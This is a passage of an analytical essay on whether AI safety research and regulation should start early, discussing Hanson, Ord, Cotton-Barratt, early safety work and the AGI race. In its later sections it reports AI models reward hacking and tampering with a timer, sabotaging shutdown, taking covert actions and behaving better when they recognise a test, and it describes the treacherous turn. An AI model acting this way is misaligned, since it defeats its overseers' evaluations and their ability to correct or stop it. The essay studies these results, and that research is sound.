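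Anthropic's pause is harder to interpret. On 30 November Amodei announced, in a second essay, that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that calls this a very substantial delay, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Amodei also wrote that no incident at Anthropic, or credible concern about one, had prompted the pause. If so, Anthropic acted without an alarm, as Yudkowsky had recommended.

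Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes a further experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, which they would revise over time.

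Outsiders doubt how much these steps amount to. The newsletter Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or will see the day that pretraining begins. It adds that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. It also found that the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, before selling shares to the public, lists the delay among the risks to investors. The delay is more likely to be real because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller research projects continued throughout, although Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees to safety and related work. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely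 read AI newsletter, argues more fundamentally that Anthropic's standards, though better than some, are still woefully inadequate, and that by racing to build superintelligence the company draws others into the race.

US President Donald Trump refused to slow AI development. On 13 September, he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*). Later that month, however, he signed a voluntary accord with the developers.

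Unlike a student who takes his cue from the calm faces around him, Trump had heard the warnings from the people best placed to give them, but he cared more about something else. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that he sees AI as a contest with China, and that he and his allies regard the warnings as overblown or self-serving. Common knowledge of a danger does not produce agreement among people who disagree about what they would lose by responding. The fire-alarm comparison leaves this out, because people lose almost nothing by leaving a burning building and gain no advantage by staying.

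Even people who took the incidents seriously disagreed about how to respond. The Townhall column accepts that the developers had been reckless, but argues that they should spend at least 75% of their computing power on serving customers and researchers rather than slow down. It also cites a September poll in which a majority favoured an immediate halt to work on superintelligence, though it doesn't name the pollster.

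In mid-September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Garekar thought that significant safety legislation was unlikely before major incidents occurred. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had considered the attack serious enough to sign a letter, but it evidently was not the major incident lawmakers were waiting for. This is close to what Yudkowsky meant when he said that the smoke would always be arguable.

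By November the disagreement had moved from whether AI had dangers to whether governments should do anything about them. Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*). In his second essay, at the end of the month, Amodei argued that only a law could make every developer comply. He wanted Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one.

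## Is early work worth doing, or should the money be saved?

According to premise 4 of the case for waiting, a government that wants to act on the dangers of AI can do very little that is useful now, because safety methods and laws depend on details that nobody knows yet. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has made a careful version of this argument. He expects AI to become a large part of the world and to deserve a fair amount of effort eventually, and he objects only to spending that effort now.

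### Hanson's argument

Hanson explained his view in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, and restated it with new examples in his 2022 essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* His view rests on three claims, about knowledge, money and the shape of progress.

People have usually controlled a technology by knowing in detail how it does concrete tasks. Engineers looking for weaknesses in a nuclear plant ask what happens if this strut breaks or that pipe bursts, and they need a particular design to do that. Hanson says people can almost never do this with an abstract description of a system. He imagines people in the year 1000 being asked to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. They could have done nothing useful, even if they had founded a research field.

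The argument for saving the money is that, if invested now, it will pay for far more analysis later, when analysts will also know more, so spending it now needs a special reason.

Hanson accepts one such reason in principle, which is that progress might be "lumpy", meaning it comes in large jumps. Suppose the average forecast puts general AI 200 years away. If it depends on a single breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, the chance of it next year is 1 in 200, and he agrees that this is high enough to act on. But if it depends on thousands of small advances, delays and lucky breaks will mostly cancel out. General AI might then come 10% early or 10% late, and there would be practically no chance of it next year.

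He thinks the history of innovation looks much more like thousands of small advances. The best locomotives from about 1800 onwards improved mostly in small steps, and the most-cited papers in every academic field receive only a small share of all citations. If AI progresses in the same way, its failures will appear on a small scale first. Nobody had to work out road safety before there were cars, because each crash was small and people could learn from many of them.

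Hanson would still have some people think about the problem now, so that someone notices when it is time to work on it. He thinks ten to a hundred people would be enough. He would also set up a tracking system, which could use O*NET, a database that rates about 800 kinds of American job by how automated they are. He found that 25 mundane variables predict half of the variation in automation between jobs, and that this pattern hardly changed in twenty years, so a break in it might show that AI had begun to matter. He has no objection to work on problems that already exist, such as deepfakes and hacking.

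### Working without a design

In *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that there will be far more safety work to do once people know what they are building, but he thinks there is also plenty to do beforehand. Researchers can already ask how to make a system safe if its builders use methods like today's, or what exactly it would mean for a system to have a limited impact. Byrnes does not expect such problems to resolve themselves, or even to become much easier, as AI advances.

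He also thinks that some decisions can't wait, such as whether to build agents with goals of their own or tools that only answer questions. If researchers show that a type of design is hard to control while it is still decades from working, people can choose another fairly easily. Once working code is on the internet, it will be very hard to get the whole world to agree not to run it.

Some early findings apply to a broad class of systems. For example, a program that learns from rewards may find a way to collect the reward without doing the task. This problem comes from learning by reward, so researchers can study it without knowing the details of any future program.

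Experience with working systems, which Hanson wants to wait for, could also mislead. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the "treacherous turn". A system whose goals conflict with those of its builders has a reason to behave well while they can switch it off, and to stop once they can't. Its builders would then be reassured by years of good behavior without learning anything about its goals.

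Hanson expects competition to limit the damage in such a case. He compares losing control of an AI to a coup in which a firm's managers stop answering to its owners. In *AI Risk Again*, he argues that if each venture is a small part of the world, people as a whole will do fine even though some owners lose their ventures. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* rejects the comparison, arguing that our ability to direct groups of humans is very weak evidence that we could direct a system far more intelligent than any person or organisation. Competition would protect people only if no single system got far ahead of the rest, so this dispute depends on the one about jumps.

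The year 1000 makes early work look absurd partly because it is more than nine centuries before nuclear weapons. Szilard is a closer comparison. He thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission, and looked for it in the wrong elements, including beryllium. His technical work was largely wasted, as Hanson would expect. But he saw that the idea was dangerous without knowing the right element, and in 1936 he assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

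### Gradual progress can still be fast

Hanson's view of how AI progresses has held up better than the conclusion he draws from it. METR's time horizon has grown fairly smoothly from model to model, but it rose about 200-fold in the three years from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. Hanson argued in 2019 that if it has taken many decades to get halfway to general AI, the other half is very unlikely to take only five years. That is true if progress is steady, but if the relevant quantity doubles every four months, the halfway point comes four months before the end.

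Gradual progress doesn't make waiting safe either. Byrnes describes a decade or two in which AI systems slowly become more powerful and their accidents get worse each year. People propose many fixes, but some don't work and others make the systems less useful, so developers keep using the more powerful designs. Some countries try to regulate while others tell themselves that a more capable system will solve the problem. He argues that if AGI takes N years and the safety research takes N + 5, people are in trouble even if progress is gradual.

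This also answers a question in Hanson's 2022 essay. He is puzzled that many experts reject the idea of a sudden jump but still want to work on AI risk immediately. A commenter on *Linkpost*, a forum discussion of the essay, pointed out that expecting jumps is only one reason for concern. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher well known for expecting gradual progress, also worries about AI risk.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, is more optimistic. In his newsletter *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, he says people will see problems in advance and solve them, because nobody wants to build an AI with the wrong goals. He adds that researchers usually take less than ten years either to solve a cleanly stated algorithmic problem or to prove that it has no solution, but that AI safety may take longer because nobody has stated the problem cleanly.

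Hanson's evidence doesn't rule out jumps either. Byrnes gives the example of the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove for about a century when Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. Perelman built on earlier ideas, but nobody knew how close those ideas were to a proof until he had one. Citations in mathematics have the same distribution as in other fields, so sudden advances can happen in a field with that distribution.

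Hanson's rule is to found a research field when the time left until people need it is roughly the time it takes to build. People who favour early work could accept this rule, and they disagree with him mostly about when general AI will arrive. In 2019 he thought it was probably at least a century away and perhaps several, and with that much time left, nearly any preparation can wait.

### The message from the aliens

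People who favour early work often cite an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In a 2014 article for The Independent, he, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek asked whether, if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, humanity would just tell them to call when they get here. In Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, according to Time's *Stuart Russell*, the aliens email that they will come in 30 to 50 years and get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

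In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued that anyone who says it is too early to prepare for an alien landing in thirty years should be able to produce a schedule of what to do and how long before the landing to start each part. He argued that someone without such a schedule is procrastinating. He also thought that anyone who honestly couldn't find a way to prepare would be alarmed, and would spend at least two hours trying to think of something.

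The example assumes that the aliens exist and have named a date, which is much of what sceptics dispute. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the space industry has no alarm for alien invasions because nobody can be sure there are aliens until the first ship appears. But people still need a schedule when the date is uncertain, and they can make one by counting backwards from the landing, whenever it turns out to be.

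Hanson offers part of such a schedule. He suggests how many researchers there should be for now, proposes a way to track progress, and says the time to build a field will come when experts judge that few problems remain. He does not estimate how long the work after that would take. His interviewers asked him twice how many years ahead people should start, and he gave no figure either time.

### Which work gains from an early start?

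In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2014) argued that the answer depends on the type of work. Existential risks are risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

Like Hanson, Ord sees a reason to delay direct research on a distant risk, which is that it's hard to tell far in advance what work will be useful. He calls this nearsightedness. A researcher who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may learn that some other part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that such specific research would be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

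Other work is worth more when people do it early. A movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if it changes course sooner, and a person who learns a skill early has longer to use it. Recruiting can compound, because some recruits will recruit others. Ord estimated that an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later, while an hour's pay invested in the stock market might buy two hours of work after two or three decades. If Ord is right, Hanson has compared spending with the wrong investment, since money spent on building a field may grow much faster than money in a fund. But the growth slows once the people who are easiest to interest have joined, and Ord warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse.

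Some research also has what Ord calls serial depth, meaning that each stage has to wait for the one before, like the storeys of a skyscraper. He was least sure about this effect. The business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how early such research would have to start.

He concluded that the following decade should go mostly to setting direction, improving skills and growing, and later decades to direct research. He relied on surveys that gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. He made exceptions for direct research that could show whether a risk was real or give the subject enough academic standing to attract others. A reader added that doing interesting research helps a group attract people who want to do research rather than just discuss it.

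In January 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum promoted the essay again and asked readers whether the movement should have spent more of the past decade on growth and less on research. One person who said yes argued that the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for its problems. Another said that people who expect AI soon already dominated the discussion more than their arguments justified.

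### Preparing for the early scenarios

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason for more direct research, even though he assumed that general AI would probably come late. Many people will have had time to work on making it safe if it comes in sixty years, but only those already working on this can help if it comes in ten. In the ten-year case, each person does a larger share of the total work, so an extra year of work makes more difference.

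He compared a "soon" problem, in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, with a "later" one, in which it takes 20 to 70. The value of a little extra work on either is the probability of facing that problem multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argued, the chance of success grows roughly with the logarithm of the total effort. The benefit of one more unit is then proportional to 1 divided by that total, which gives

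v(S) ÷ v(L) = [p(S) ÷ p(L)] × [n(S) ÷ n(L)] × [r(L) ÷ r(S)]

Here v is the value of extra work on the sooner problem (S) or the later one (L), p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant present work is to it, and r is the total effort it will eventually receive. The r terms are inverted because an extra unit of work is worth less when other people do more.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimates were that the near-term problem was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the near-term problem as to the later one, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much total effort. Multiplying these ratios gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the near-term problem was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one.

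That calculation leaves out Ord's point about growth. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase in the total work done so far remains a 1% increase permanently. Only the total to date then matters, and the median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work. The result was 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which slightly favours the later problem. He thought the truth lay between the two models and suspected that people were neglecting the early scenarios.

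The estimates varied so much that combining all the lowest figures in the first model gives about 0.12, while combining all the highest gives 153. Each quantity also had only five to eight estimates, all from people at one institute. The model mainly shows that an unlikely scenario can still deserve a large share of the work. Cotton-Barratt also explained why people might avoid such work. If a researcher spends twenty years preparing for an early arrival that had a 1% chance, those years will almost certainly look wasted afterwards, even if the decision was sensible.

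### An illustration of saving and spending

The numbers in this example are invented. A foundation can pay for safety research now or invest its money for 20 years at 5% a year, which turns each pound into £2.65 (1.05²⁰). Early work has a 30% chance of being relevant to the systems that eventually arrive, compared with 90% for later work. There is also a 20% chance that general AI arrives before the foundation spends its savings, making the savings useless.

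If returns are linear, so that twice the money does twice the good, a pound saved is worth 2.65 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.91 and a pound spent now is worth 0.3. Saving a pound therefore does about six times as much good as spending it now. On these assumptions, Hanson's argument is correct and the foundation should save everything.

Now suppose that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of spending does the same amount of good. If the foundation spends a share x now, the total value is

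0.3 × ln(x) + 0.72 × ln(2.65 × (1 − x))

where 0.72 is 0.9 × 0.8. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the growth factor contributes 0.72 × ln(2.65) whatever x is. It makes the foundation better off, but it gives no reason to save a larger share. The best split is the one at which moving a pound either way gains nothing. That happens when 0.3 ÷ x equals 0.72 ÷ (1 − x), and so

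x = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.72)

which is about 29%. The same growth that makes the savings larger also makes each saved pound less useful, because it joins a bigger pile.

Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, spending nothing now is never optimal under the formula. Anyone who uses it has therefore already assumed that a little early work is valuable. Hanson accepts that assumption, since he wants ten to a hundred people working on the problem.

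A small donor has to consider what everyone else spends. If everyone spends E now and L later, an extra pound is worth 0.3 ÷ E if spent now and 1.91 ÷ L if saved. Spending now is therefore better whenever L is more than about 6.4 times E. The researchers Cotton-Barratt asked expected about ten times as much effort on the later problem as on the soon one. If spending now and later differed by the same factor, the donor should spend now, even though early work is only a third as likely to be relevant.

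Lead time strengthens the case for early work. Suppose general AI has even odds of arriving within 20 years, which is closer to what surveys of researchers suggest, with the same chance in each year. The share to spend now rises from 29% to 40%. If the work funded by the savings takes another ten years, it will be ready in time only if general AI takes more than 30 years to arrive. The chance of that is 35%, so the share to spend now rises to about 49%. With linear returns, waiting is still better, but by a factor of less than three instead of six.

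Even this understates the problem for research whose stages must be done in order. If a project has five such stages that each take three years, no amount of money will finish it in ten years. Savings can also lose buying power. If researchers' pay rises by 5% a year, the foundation's £2.65 will hire no more of them than £1 does now. On the other hand, AI systems that do research could make later work much cheaper, which would help those who waited, if the systems were safe enough to trust with it.

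### What carried over from before 2018

The 30% chance of relevance in the illustration is a guess, but some early work now has a track record. In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky cited three papers to show that useful research was already possible. Two were research agendas from his institute, MIRI. The third was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities.

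*Concrete Problems* used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might cause a harmful side effect, such as knocking over a vase because going round it takes longer. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might close its eyes, which is reward hacking. The other three problems were supervising a system when people can't check everything it does, letting it explore without doing damage, and keeping it reliable in situations unlike its training. All five still apply to language models that write software, although its authors had no such model to study in 2016.

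A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), tackled the problem of supervision directly. They showed a person two short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. A second program learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score, and the first program then trained to get high scores. If the two clips score a and b, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

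eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

so equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip. Nobody had to write down what a good backflip is.

This method carried over to language models almost unchanged. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues used comparisons of written answers to train versions of GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT later that year, so the method was about five years old when it was first widely needed. This early safety research was clearly not wasted, although the method might have been developed anyway, since other researchers had already worked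 on learning from preferences and companies had commercial reasons to want obedient models.

MIRI's main programme, called agent foundations, has a weaker record. It sought a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent should reason and choose, whatever its design. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reports work on decision theory, including a puzzle about the smoking lesion, a thought experiment in which a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking is then a sign of cancer but not a cause, and the question is whether that is a reason not to smoke. A year earlier, MIRI researchers had published a well-regarded method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. Developers don't use these results to train language models. In his 2019 interview, Hanson praised people who worry about AI risk for advancing decision theory, which he thought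 had been stuck, but he valued this as philosophy, not as preparation for AI.

In 2018 MIRI announced new lines of research that it would mostly keep private, and at the end of 2020 it reported limited progress on them. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI changed course because it thought research was very unlikely to succeed in the time left, so the change doesn't clearly support Hanson's view. The programme may have failed because it was too abstract, it started too late, or the problem is very hard, and we can't tell which from the result alone.

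The work that carried over best came from experiments on the learning systems of the day. This supports Hanson's claim that people need concrete systems to work on, but they didn't need to wait for general AI, because game-playing programs and simulated robots were concrete enough to produce a method that language models later needed. Early research also helped the field grow, as Ord had hoped. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, effort shifted towards a technical agenda in 2014, and the funder Open Philanthropy made the subject a focus area in 2016 and then greatly increased its giving.

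### Predicted failures that have since appeared

Researchers now routinely find reward hacking. METR tested OpenAI's 2025 model o3 on tasks in AI research engineering, where the model could often see how the scoring worked, and found reward hacking in about 30% of 128 runs. On a larger set of software tasks, where o3 usually couldn't see this, the rate was under 1%. In one case, METR asked for a faster program, but o3 instead found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timer. This is the same problem as the 2016 example of the robot closing its eyes. The difference between the two rates suggests that reward hacking depends heavily on whether the model can see how it is scored.

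Researchers at MIRI and Oxford described another problem in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). A system that is trying to finish a task has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't finish once it is off. The researchers tried to design goals that would remove this reason but found no satisfactory solution. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. When the instructions didn't mention allowing the shutdown, one model, o3, sabotaged it in 79 of 100 runs. When they asked o3 to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100.

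Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, then showed that the resistance could come from unclear instructions. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the resistance disappeared in their tests. That makes a desire to survive a less likely explanation, but *Corrigibility* had not assumed such a desire, since its argument was about systems whose only goal is to finish their task.

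The treacherous turn is harder to test, because a system hiding its goals would also behave well in the test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) tests for a simpler sign of it, a model secretly withholding or distorting information that matters to its task. Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI models to consider written rules against this before acting, then tried them on 26 evaluations that differed from the training. o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and further experiments showed that this recognition made them behave better, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

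## How early talk of general AI shapes research

Even if early safety research is useful, early talk of general AI could do net harm by changing what everyone else works on. This is the part of premise 5 that concerns research. The modest version of the claim is that such talk draws money and people towards a badly chosen goal. The more serious version is that people who warned about general AI helped start the race to build it.

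### Did the warnings start the race?

The best-known evidence is a tweet from 3 February 2023, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. According to Altman, Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". By then, Yudkowsky had been warning for most of two decades that AGI could be a catastrophe.

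The claim about DeepMind has independent support. Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in 2010 and needed an investor who would fund research with no near-term product. The journalist Cade Metz writes in his 2021 book *Genius Makers* that Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to Peter Thiel, who was already giving money to Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel's venture fund became one of DeepMind's first investors.

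In February 2015, ten months before he launched OpenAI with Elon Musk and others, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In May he emailed Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. The email later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In 2021 Dario Amodei, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, founded Anthropic with several other former OpenAI employees, and they too gave safety as their reason.

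Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's warnings reached the founders, who cited the danger when explaining why they should build AGI themselves. We can't observe what would have happened without the warnings, so these facts don't show that the race would have started later, or not at all.

Companies whose research leaders dismissed the danger partly show how the field might have developed without early talk of AGI. Facebook opened an AI laboratory under Yann LeCun in 2013, Baidu hired Ng in 2014, and both companies invested heavily in neural networks. Commercial interest had jumped in 2012, when a neural network from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and Google bought the winners' company within months. Competition in machine learning would therefore almost certainly have happened anyway. It is much less certain that anyone would have aimed at AGI so early, or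 spent as much as OpenAI did on a single language model in 2020.

Altman's remark also treats two parts of Yudkowsky's message as one. Anyone who warns about general AI is claiming that it is possible and would be immensely powerful, and also that it would be dangerous. Some listeners accept the first claim and discount the second. Enthusiasts such as Goertzel, whom Legg had worked for before founding DeepMind, were also spreading the first claim, and they would have continued even if the people giving warnings had stayed silent.

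Even if the warnings did speed up the race, they may have brought preparation forward by more. Let T be the year general AI arrives, S the year a piece of preparation starts and L the number of years it takes. The time to spare is then

T − (S + L)

If warnings make general AI arrive *a* years earlier and make preparation start *b* years earlier, the time available to prepare changes by *b* − *a* years. Suppose that without warnings, safety research would have begun eight years later and general AI would have arrived three years later. The warnings then added five years of preparation time. If they had instead brought general AI forward by ten years, they would have reduced that time by two years. Nobody has a good estimate of either number, so we can't tell from Altman's remark or the founding of the companies whether the warnings did more harm than good.

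### Talk of a race

That sum also assumes that L stays the same, but competition can change how carefully people work. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, written when talk of an AI race was becoming common, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race. Some of the talk reflected real changes, because companies were competing for a limited pool of talented researchers and China had announced its aim of global leadership. But they warned that a race could give developers a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict between countries more likely.

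The narrative can have some of these effects even if it is false. A laboratory that wants to be first and believes its closest rival is six months behind can spend several months testing a new model and still expect to release it first. If its managers come to believe the rival is only one month behind, they will be tempted to cut the testing to a few weeks, whether or not the rival has gained on them.

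Nuclear history has a close parallel. In 1939 Szilard drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The warning was sincere, but it helped start a race. Fear of a German bomb drove the American project, although Germany never came close to building one.

Much of the later talk of an AI race has come from people who oppose the safety warnings. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes how technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was China achieving global dominance while the West did not. Such talk may well do harm, but that is a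 poor reason for researchers to stop discussing safety while general AI seems distant, because their silence would not stop Andreessen from promoting a race.

### Promises and money

Talk of general AI can also affect research through funding. Fortune (2025) reported in March that predictions of imminent AGI, such as Amodei's claim that it could come as early as 2026, helped justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware and energy.

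In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) distinguishes ordinary hype from what he calls deep hype. Ordinary hype usually concerns a product or a breakthrough, and it fades when the results disappoint. Deep hype consists of promises to transform civilisation at some unspecified time. Because nobody can check such promises in the present, he argues, investors and journalists stay interested for much longer. He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that keep AGI hype going. Four concern the technology itself (what AGI is, what it will do, when it will arrive and how it will make money). The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, international relations, human survival and ethics.

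Belsunces Gonçalves uses public statements and sums of money as evidence. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and in April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then the largest private funding round for any technology company. Altman has predicted that AGI will make many goods dramatically cheaper, but has also said that the world will mostly go on in the same way. These examples show that vague and even conflicting promises are compatible with enormous investment. But Belsunces Gonçalves doesn't explain how he chose the statements, so a reader can't tell how typical they are. He also places the open letter calling for a pause in AI training six days after a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, although it came out on 22 March.

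His other claims are interpretation. He argues that venture capitalists cultivate the uncertainty to gain money and power, that they use it to escape democratic control, and that changes in AGI forecasts often reflect funding cycles. The last claim could be tested by comparing executives' forecasts before and after funding rounds, then comparing both with forecasts from people who aren't raising money. He does not do this, and his own examples fit the claim poorly. In 2011 Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and in 2025 Hassabis said that it would begin to arrive in 2030. If DeepMind's founders had always kept AGI the same number of years away, the date would have slipped by about fourteen years instead of two. Surveyed researchers, most of whom had no company to finance, also moved their forecasts earlier after 2022.

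Another weakness of his theory is that it counts both utopian promises and warnings of extinction as fuel for the hype. If every statement about AGI supports the theory, none can count against it. The suspicion behind it is common, however. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, published a report on the future of research. Its chapter on ethics and safety describes a concern among some researchers that companies emphasise extreme outcomes to make their work seem more significant, and adds that one can reasonably wonder whether companies benefit from a narrative in which their technology ends humanity (AAAI, 2025).

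### Should AGI be the field's guiding goal?

In *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen colleagues argue that talk of AGI worsens six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call one trap the illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume that they want the same thing. For example, a company may support AGI research because it wants profitable software, and a psychologist because she wants a theory of the mind. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the word AGI already carries so much cultural weight that careful definitions won't stop people from projecting their hopes and fears onto it. They accept that better definitions may help, such as Google DeepMind's, which grades systems by breadth and performance. They also accept that a disputed concept can be useful, since people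 disagree about privacy and fairness too.

A vague goal also makes bad science easier. If nobody has specified what would count as imagination in a machine, a team can claim that its model has it, and no experiment can prove the team wrong. Many machine-learning papers also present exploratory work as if it had tested a hypothesis fixed in advance. These faults are older than the current interest in AGI. In the 1970s, McCarthy complained about researchers who got a computer to do something new without explaining how. The position paper doesn't show that AGI makes the problem worse, because it doesn't compare papers that invoke AGI with similar papers that don't.

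The third trap is to present a goal as purely technical when it involves choices about what matters. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence as an example. The measure gives more weight to simple environments, so skill at a simple abstract puzzle can count for more than skill at nursing. A defender could answer that Legg and Hutter were measuring ability and left others to decide what it is worth. That answer works less well when the measure becomes a goal, because researchers who try to raise a score are choosing to value the abilities that raise it.

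Researchers may also adopt a goal because of luck or incentives rather than sufficient scientific or social merit, which the paper calls the goal lottery. Benchmarks are the clearest case. A top score brings publicity, money and promotion, so researchers work on whatever raises the score. But the score may be a poor guide to performance in use, because test questions leak into training data or developers tune their systems to the test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worried that developers would come to target even the ARC tests, which François Chollet designed to measure the learning of new skills. Their worry looks reasonable now that OpenAI has advertised Astra as saturating ARC-AGI-3, a claim that the foundation's like-for-like score does not support.

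Their other example of the goal lottery can support the opposite conclusion. For decades the field neglected neural networks while industry invested in expert systems, narrow programs built from rules that specialists supplied. DeepMind's founders also pursued an unfashionable goal when they set out to build AGI in 2010, and at that time the goal made research more varied. It can reduce variety now that so much money goes to it, but then the cause is the concentration of money, and another dominant goal could have the same effect.

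Generality debt, as the paper calls it, resembles the technical debt that programmers build up when they take shortcuts they must fix later. A developer who claims that a system can do anything can put off deciding what it is for, who will use it and how well it must work. Engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, but nobody can list those conditions for a system meant to work in every environment. This is perhaps the paper's best point for AI regulators. However, the problem comes from general-purpose products, which now exist, and it would remain even if everyone stopped using the term AGI. Hospitals and banks can reduce the debt by testing a general model on the specific job they want it to do.

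The last trap is exclusion, since very few people choose the goals of AGI developers, even those who hope to serve everyone. The paper cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits, which is very different from the definition in OpenAI's charter. Specialists in medicine, education or psychology may have little say in research meant to match their expertise. Even leading universities have only a fraction of the computing power that companies use. The best reply is that large models are expensive and commercially useful whatever people call them, so access to computing would still be unequal if the field gave up on AGI.

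Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. They propose supporting and benefiting human beings as the overarching goal, if the field needs one. This goal is at least as vague as AGI, and OpenAI could say it already pursues it.

The strongest objection to the paper's emphasis on specific goals is that much of the progress in translation was a by-product of building general language models. Researchers might have missed that progress if they had been funded only to pursue specific goals. But the paper calls for many approaches, and funders can support general methods without making one idea of AGI the field's purpose. The paper's argument is therefore stronger against concentrating on AGI than against working on it at all. It gives no reason to postpone analysis or safety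 research, since anyone who wants to judge whether AGI is a good goal has to discuss it first.

### What AI researchers told AAAI

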